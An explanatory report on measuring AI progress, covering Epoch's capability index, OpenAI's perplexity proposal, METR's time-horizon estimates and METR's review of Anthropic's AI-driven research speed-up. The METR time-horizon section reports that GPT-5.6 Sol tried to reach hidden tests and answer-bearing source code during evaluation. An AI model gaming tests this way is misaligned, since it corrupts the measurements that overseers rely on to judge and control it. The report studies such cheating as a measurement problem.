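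One could also define ability as φ = *e*^θ. With the formula rewritten to match, every predicted score stays the same, so benchmark results can't show which scale is better. But linear growth in θ becomes exponential growth in φ, and a scale that compressed the top end could turn the 2024 acceleration into steady progress. Similarly, IQ scores rank people, but the gap between 115 and 130 need not represent the same difference in intelligence as the gap between 85 and 100.

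This objection is correct, but the break is still meaningful. Removing the break would require a reason to think that a point gained above roughly 130 is worth only half as much as one gained below, and the ECI alone doesn't provide one. The objection does mean that the slope can't be read as the growth rate of anything outside the tests. Converting it into such a quantity requires other data. By Epoch's estimate, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

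Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from the ECI with records of actual work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times the lengths OpenAI recorded on its own internal work and 41 times Google's. This is stronger evidence against the conversion than against the index, because a model can be a constant factor worse at messy work than at benchmark tasks and still improve at the same rate on both. However, Naam reports that the gap has been growing, with OpenAI's internal figure rising much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation. If that continues, the ECI's slope will overstate how fast models are becoming useful in research.

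### Perplexity, a yardstick without exam questions

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress without benchmarks. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the resulting model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better.

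Log-perplexity, also known as the pretraining loss, is based on the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. It is the average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities over the whole text, with the sign reversed. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a value of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on a test set drawn from the company's own code. The model therefore gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on average (a geometric average, since the calculation uses logarithms). GPT-4's value of 0.91 corresponds to 40%.

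Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as this number falls. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing. OpenAI began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another when it moved to a model at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. He wants AI developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stop at each limit until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models.

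Perplexity has advantages as a measure of acceleration because nobody has to write harder questions every year, and the same text can be used to test GPT-3.5 and a model four years newer. OpenAI's chart also shows a much sharper break than the ECI does. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the chart, excluding an internal OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

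The factor of seven depends on an unusual comparison period. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.08 in roughly a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the recent improvement began with GPT-5.3. Most of the slow line is therefore a plateau. The pace in 2026 is only about twice as fast as it was between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

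Some of the plateau may be an artefact. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart may not correct for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in 2024 to how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress, but it could not have produced a sudden improvement two years later. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though the test set is small. One outside result gives the recent values some support. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set, splitting the text the same way, and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

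OpenAI lists four weaknesses of its own proposal. Companies use different test sets and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses improvements made after pretraining, including the ability to reason at length. Finally, no model can predict text perfectly, so perplexity has a floor at some unknown value above zero, and near that floor small gains in perplexity would represent large gains in ability. The ECI has a similar problem with units, but the problem is worse here and works in the opposite direction, because approaching a floor makes progress look slower. The floor therefore cannot explain the steep fall in 2026.

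Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it leaves out RL. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, which set OpenAI's published losses against scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

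| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss span 22 points on the ECI, about a year and a half of progress at the index's current pace. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but is weaker than two of them. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

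Kaplan's other two objections concern the use of loss as a limit. As the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) summarises them, a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, and a cap on pretraining alone would push companies to do more RL, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to misbehave. He would rather combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The first objection matters less for past figures, because OpenAI had no limit to evade when it trained those models. The second applies to past figures too. Anyone who followed only perplexity from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI's progress had almost stopped, although the ECI sped up in those years.

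In 2026 the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. Loss began to fall steeply in February, but the ECI stayed on its trend, as did the METR capabilities index that accompanies *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. This is plausible because a benchmark score reflects both what a model learned in pretraining and how much it gains from reasoning at length, whereas perplexity reflects only what it learned in pretraining. A steady ECI could therefore hide a change in where the gains come from, with pretraining speeding up just as the easy gains from RL run out.

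OpenAI's explanation for the steep fall gives limited support to the idea of a loop. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models.

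## The length of tasks AI can complete

Unlike benchmark indices, the time horizon measures progress in hours of human work. On this measure, the best models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as before. But the individual estimates have become much less certain, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure the length of a task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish it as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.

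The tasks are all measured by how long they take a person, and they have to vary enormously in length. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, no single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three collections. One contains 66 small steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. At the other end, RE-Bench has problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

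METR then connects a model to tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the ECI uses, to predict success from the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

probability of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. The exponent *k* describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

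Suppose a model tries five tasks of each length, six times each, which makes 30 attempts per length.

| Human time | Successes out of 30 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 15 | 50% | even |
| 4 hours | 10 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 6 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds halve whenever the length doubles, so *k* is 1 and the curve runs exactly through these results. The 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If a model released four months later got the same success rates on tasks twice as long, its 50% horizon would be four hours, and the doubling time would be four months. METR finds the trend by plotting the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line.

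Real curves can be much flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Their ratio is almost 11, compared with 4 in the example, so *k* is about 0.6. On that curve, the model fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks.

Length also explains only part of what makes a task hard for a model. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore an average across tasks of that length, and the model's success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower.

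The people in the comparison are also new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who needs longer than someone who knows the project. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist in the exact field could be up to ten times faster. A model with an eight-hour horizon is therefore still some way from doing what an experienced employee does in a day.

### Faster growth since 2024

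METR's first trend, published in March 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists later estimates for some of the best-known models. The last column of the table gives the doubling time implied by each pair of neighbouring estimates.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
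| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The doubling time gets shorter with each row, as it would in a takeoff. The first drop is large, and other estimates support it. The second drop depends entirely on the figure for Opus 4.6, which is very uncertain.

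Part of the measured growth also depends on METR's choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR switched to a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, but the estimates for older ones fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimated time horizon for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time calculated from those two models fell from 6.2 months to 4.9.

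METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It moved to different testing software at the same time, but found this had little effect. If the task set changes between two estimates, a 20% change in the doubling time is no evidence that progress has sped up. The larger change since 2024 is better supported, because it had already appeared on the old tasks.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this reanalysis, difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a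 model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

The best models crossed most of that flat stretch in 2024. GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes, and o1, at the end of the year, had a horizon of 40 minutes. Some of that year's rapid growth probably came from the scale. But the flat stretch cannot explain the growth from 40 minutes to several hours, because difficulty does increase with length in that range. If anything, models had to improve faster there to maintain the same doubling time.

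### Why the newest estimates are so uncertain

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the estimate of three hours for GPT-5 is correct, the low end implies that time horizons doubled about every eight months between the two models, and the high end implies that they doubled about every six weeks. On the time-horizon data alone, Lee was right to conclude in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

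The intervals widen because locating the 50% point requires tasks that the model fails. If a model solves 80% of eight-hour tasks in a suite that contains nothing longer, its 50% horizon is 32 hours when *k* is 1, as in the example, and about 86 hours with the flatter curve of Opus 4.5. Both curves give 80% at eight hours, so only results on longer tasks can show which one is right.

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to build and to test on people. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. The extra tasks still reduced the uncertainty for Opus 4.5, lowering the upper limit from 4.4 times the central estimate on the old set to 2.3 times on the new one.

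Claude Mythos Preview soon reached the top of the new task set as well. METR added it in May 2026, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts its result at roughly 16 hours. On the same day, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The result shows that Mythos was very strong, but it is weak evidence about whether the trend had steepened again.

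Cheating caused an even larger problem the following month. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to get at hidden tests and at source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated three horizons:

- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

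The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress even at the fastest pace METR has reported. METR said none of the three was a robust measurement. Adding one of them to the chart could show either a slowdown or a sharp acceleration, depending on how the same runs were scored.

Errors in the human completion times also affect the horizons, but they matter less for the question of acceleration. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for tasks that few people had attempted or that nobody had finished. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

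The doubling time is so stable because multiplying every task length by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened.

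The same reasoning applies to Witkin's broader objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people or AI systems, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Witkin also considers the sample of human testers small and biased. These are good reasons not to treat a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of ordinary work. They are weaker reasons to doubt the trend, because newer and older models were tested on the same kind of artificial task. The trend would still mislead if companies had become better at training for such tasks in particular, which is quite possible.

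### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues' title mentions both rapid improvement and growing difficulty in measuring it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This is evidence of continued fast progress, but not of the steadily shrinking doubling times that would indicate a takeoff.

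METR also gave models work that requires judgement and matters for AI research. In one exercise, models had to design new tests of AI capabilities, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models have still improved at designing tests. Newsroom America reports that newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is real progress, even if the bar apparently lies below the point where the staff would want to use the result. But verbal grades have no doubling time, so nobody can say whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" was faster or slower than the one before it. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

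The weak results on judgement make sense, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. Someone who picks a new research direction may not learn for months whether it was a good choice, and even then the outcome may owe more to luck or other people's work. Companies can't run thousands of such attempts in a day of training.

Automatic scores can miss a lot, even in programming. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

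The effect on a takeoff depends on whether judgement lags by a fixed amount or keeps falling further behind. If the lag is fixed, models would become good at choosing experiments some time after they became good at running them, and the loop would just start later. If the lag keeps growing, a company could have agents that complete weeks of programming while people still decide what is worth programming. Those decisions would then limit the speed of research, as Amdahl's law describes.

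There is some evidence for each possibility. METR found similar exponential growth across fields that started at very different levels, which fits a fixed lag. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. But Naam found a growing gap between benchmarks and actual work at OpenAI. Most of this evidence concerns jobs that someone has already defined. There is less evidence on how well AI decides which jobs to do, and the verdict on METR's test designs is one of the few direct measurements of anything close to that.

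### Converting between the ECI and task length

The rule of thumb that five ECI points go with one doubling of the time horizon makes it possible to compare the two trends. Naam applies it to the 80% horizon. If the index rises by *v* points a year, the doubling time in months is therefore

12 × 5/*v*

The table applies this to Epoch AI's slopes before the 2024 break (8 points a year) and after it (14 or 15, depending on the analysis). OpenAI measured a faster 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

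| Rise in the index | Implied doubling time of the 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 7.5 months |
| 14 points a year | 4.3 months |
| 15 points a year | 4.0 months |
| 16.4 points a year | 3.7 months |

The results are close to METR's own. The slower pace before 2024 matches the old seven-month doubling time, and the faster pace since then gives a doubling time of about four months, somewhat longer than the 89 days in Time Horizon 1.1. METR says its trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, so the different success rates should not matter much.

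This agreement does not amount to two independent findings of acceleration, because both measures cover many of the same models and the conversion comes from comparing those models' scores on the two scales. If one set of scores is close to a linear function of the other, a break in the first trend will also appear in the second.

The agreement makes some errors less likely, because a mistake in METR's human times would not affect the ECI, and a flaw in how Epoch joins its benchmarks would not affect METR's results. However, both measures rely heavily on the kind of programming task that companies train for. If that training raises test scores more than it raises usefulness, both trends will be too steep. The two together are therefore only slightly stronger evidence of a general acceleration than either alone.

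The two measures overlap completely when someone uses an index to estimate missing time horizons. Naam reproduces a chart in which Benjamin Todd used the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd could make this estimate without any model attempting a 40-hour task, but it assumes that the relationship between index scores and task length still holds well beyond 16 hours. METR's January tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above that length.

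## METR's inspection of Anthropic

Public indices such as the ECI leave out unreleased models and can't show what is driving progress. Anthropic gave METR data on both, and on 5 November 2026 METR reported that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The report is the best direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic redacted most of the data behind it.

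### What METR had access to

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of the data, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, computing power by type of training, records of gains in training efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and documents on research AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring acceleration met with METR often and collected much of the data. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and excluded some topics from the interviews.

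*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not offered the chance. METR's results therefore depend on the accuracy of Anthropic's own test scores and records.

### How the slope ratio works

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time, dating unreleased models from the day most employees could use them. It estimated that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope up to then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

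*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread that redraws METR's chart, gives the recent slope as about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15. At that pace, 29 points would have taken almost two years, which is why METR could say that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one.

Shortly before, Anthropic had published a ratio of 1.7 in the system card (technical report) for its model Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026.

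A few late results can change the ratio this much because the second line covers only a year. With an old slope of 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.7 would put Anthropic's best model 25 or 26 points above its October 2025 level after twelve months, and a ratio of 1.9 would put it about three points higher. dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models that seemed to be versions of the same system, so the difference between ratios of 1.7 and 1.9 is not worth much attention. The unreleased models are more useful for testing whether the rate has stayed high, which the public models were not enough to determine.

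The 95% interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, moved the ratio anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9. An assumption about difficulty can change the ratio by stretching the scale unevenly. METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that almost every version still gave a figure around two, so the low results are unusual, but the benchmark data can't rule them out.

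METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most staff on the project thought that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks "at around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it "would not be surprised" if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. A year would then bring between about 16 months and three years of progress at the old pace.

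METR says it could be overstating the acceleration, partly because, as with time horizons, progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to work that needs judgement. It could also be understating it, because the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, 80,000 Hours notes that scores have not been rising much faster than before, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

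### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is twice as fast as before, the rate has risen from 1 to 2, and AI contributed about 0.8 of that increase. Without AI, the rate would be about 1.2, so AI multiplies Anthropic's progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The AI Futures Project used the same figure in its forecast.

Part of the case rests on ruling out other explanations. Anthropic uses more computing power for training every year, but METR is confident that this growth has not sped up, so it can't explain why progress has accelerated. A wave of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours reports that METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted so long.

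One Anthropic researcher told METR in an interview that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, staff now test many more ideas. In informal polls, staff estimated that AI sped up their own work about twelvefold, which METR treated as very weak evidence. AI still helps mostly by assisting researchers, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

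Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR of a "favored interpretation" involving a factor other than AI, which is redacted in the published text, as dprkay points out.

METR thinks that causes other than help from AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and the timing supports this. A better coding agent should take a while to affect the scores, because researchers have to learn how to use it, the extra experiments have to produce something, and then the company has to train a model with the results. dprkay expects a delay of this kind and guesses three to six months for improvements in pretraining. If agents first became useful in October 2025, most of their effect should have appeared in 2026. But the slope changed in about the month when Claude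 became able to write code for hours by itself, so either there was another cause or earlier agents had helped more than people thought.

METR says that AI's share grew over the year and eventually became the largest. This is plausible and fits the usual picture of the loop. But outsiders can't reconstruct the 80% figure from what METR published, and an argument by elimination is reliable only if it considers all the plausible alternatives. The figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people.

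### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether important findings depended on the missing parts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

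The public can still examine the AECI scores, which is how dprkay redrew the chart. It can't examine the data on training efficiency or most of the analysis of what might slow Anthropic down, and that analysis matters a great deal for predicting a takeoff. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or better methods would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its view of these bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

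METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR does not sell its assessments, and it began with the view that a marked acceleration would be surprising. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, also changed his mind after the report. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own team still disagrees, so publishing the missing pages might not settle the matter. The published scores support an acceleration of uncertain size, but readers have to take the claims about its cause and future mostly on trust.

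Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the day the report came out. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

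The defence is partly reasonable. If the speed-up comes from a method that others could copy, publishing it would spread the acceleration. But the same argument would justify hiding the evidence in every future case, and outsiders need to see that evidence more as a company's progress accelerates.

### Did Anthropic just get the 2024 speed-up late?

The doublings that nostalgebraist sees at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025 may share a cause that doesn't involve feedback from AI. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. Anthropic's break is visible even in the ordinary ECI, without internal models, and it looks much like OpenAI's, with a roughly straight line on either side.

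This is a serious objection to METR's argument about how long the speed-up has lasted. The faster pace that began in 2024 has continued on the ECI for about two years, and AI's help with research probably did not start it. A change in training methods can therefore keep progress fast for much longer than the one year Anthropic's acceleration has lasted so far. This explanation also fits METR's view that something other than AI played a large role at the start.

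The late-arrival explanation accounts less well for Anthropic's current speed. If Anthropic had only caught up with OpenAI's methods, the two companies should now be improving at similar rates. But OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with about 29 for the AECI. nostalgebraist answers that Anthropic was already improving a bit faster before its break, so it is also faster after it. That small earlier difference in speed does not explain a gap this large, although the two companies' indices may not use quite the same units.

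The comparison is awkward for METR too. OpenAI's researchers also have excellent agents, but the company's index is rising only slightly faster than the public trend of 14 or 15 points a year. If AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, something must have kept it from doing the same at OpenAI. Perhaps Anthropic's staff use AI more effectively, or OpenAI's gains have yet to appear. Alternatively, part of Anthropic's acceleration may have a cause that OpenAI does not share or no longer benefits from.

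The next year should help distinguish between the explanations. Reinforcement learning already uses a very large share of training compute, and dprkay doubts that the share can double again. If late arrival explains most of the break, Anthropic's slope should hold steady or fall once the company has used up the gains from expanding reinforcement learning. If AI is doing a growing share of useful research, the slope should rise further unless something else holds it back.

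### Was Mythos a one-off jump?

Claude Mythos Preview is larger than the earlier Opus models, and larger training runs can produce sudden jumps in capability. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 AECI points above the trend for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released later, was only one point above the same trend. This pattern fits an increase in model size better than a general acceleration of research.

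A jump alone can't explain the unreleased models' scores. If the old slope of 15 points a year had continued, with a jump of about 6 points on top, Anthropic's best score would have risen by about 21 points in the year to October 2026. At METR's estimated slope, it rose by about 29. To account for the other 8 points, the underlying slope must also have increased, to about 23 points a year, or 1.5 times its old value.

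This rough calculation agrees fairly well with more careful ones. dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos and got a slope of 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview. Toby Ord's version of the argument gives about 1.4 times. dprkay concludes that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace.

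METR's finding about computing power makes a large jump less likely but does not rule it out. A single big training run can fit the long-term trend if the models around it used less computing power than the trend predicts. dprkay thinks Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could have used less. METR presumably knows whether they did, since it saw the training compute figures, but the public does not.

In a reply quoted by 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. METR's conclusion could therefore be correct even if Ord's objection to the chart is right. An outsider who can see only the chart has good reason to prefer a figure somewhat below two.

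A slope that has risen to 1.5 times its old value would still be a real acceleration, but if the jump was a one-off, Anthropic should gain about 23 points over the following year instead of 29. dprkay's version is in one way more worrying, because a rate that went from 1 to 1.5 to 2 looks more like a continuously rising slope than a single break does. METR also mentions evidence that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, but a few models over a few months can't establish that the slope is rising continuously.

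### Was Anthropic catching up with the frontier?

A ratio can be high because the new rate is high or because the old one was low. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

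The baseline has a large effect on the estimated acceleration. With a recent slope of 29 points a year, the ratio of the recent pace to the normal pace is 1.9 if the normal pace is 15 points a year, but 1.4 if it is 21. METR lists an unusually slow period before late 2025 as one reason it could be overstating the acceleration.

A company that falls behind can also improve quickly by adopting methods that have worked for others, but this should end when it takes the lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the public ECI record in June 2026, and the three unreleased models, all finished after that, stayed close to the steeper trend. Catching up may therefore explain some of the gains in late 2025 and early 2026, but it explains the months since poorly. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, whose takeoff model implied about even odds of an explosion, checked the catch-up explanation against public data.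 According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it.

Within Anthropic, too, smaller models are probably catching up with larger ones. dprkay finds that the Opus models alone have recently gained 34.8 points a year, faster than the larger Mythos models at 27 to 29. A likely reason is distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones at that rate for long, so a trend fitted only to Opus would overstate how fast Anthropic's best models are improving.

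### Anthropic's threshold

METR's estimate is also relevant to a commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safety measures to levels of risk. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By the time Anthropic reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

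The threshold requires a doubled rate of progress and a plausible case that AI is the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of this project, says the baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. METR's figure of 1.9 uses a less strict baseline, the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress may have been slow. But Anthropic only has to expect doubled progress to meet the threshold, so forecasts for its next models can be enough.

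In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

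In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When METR reviewed the previous risk report, from February, it also accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI had fully automated it.

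Anthropic's public position then changed quickly. In the week of METR's report, the company said in its S-1, the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since said the same in a later filing, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that it is evaluating the implications.

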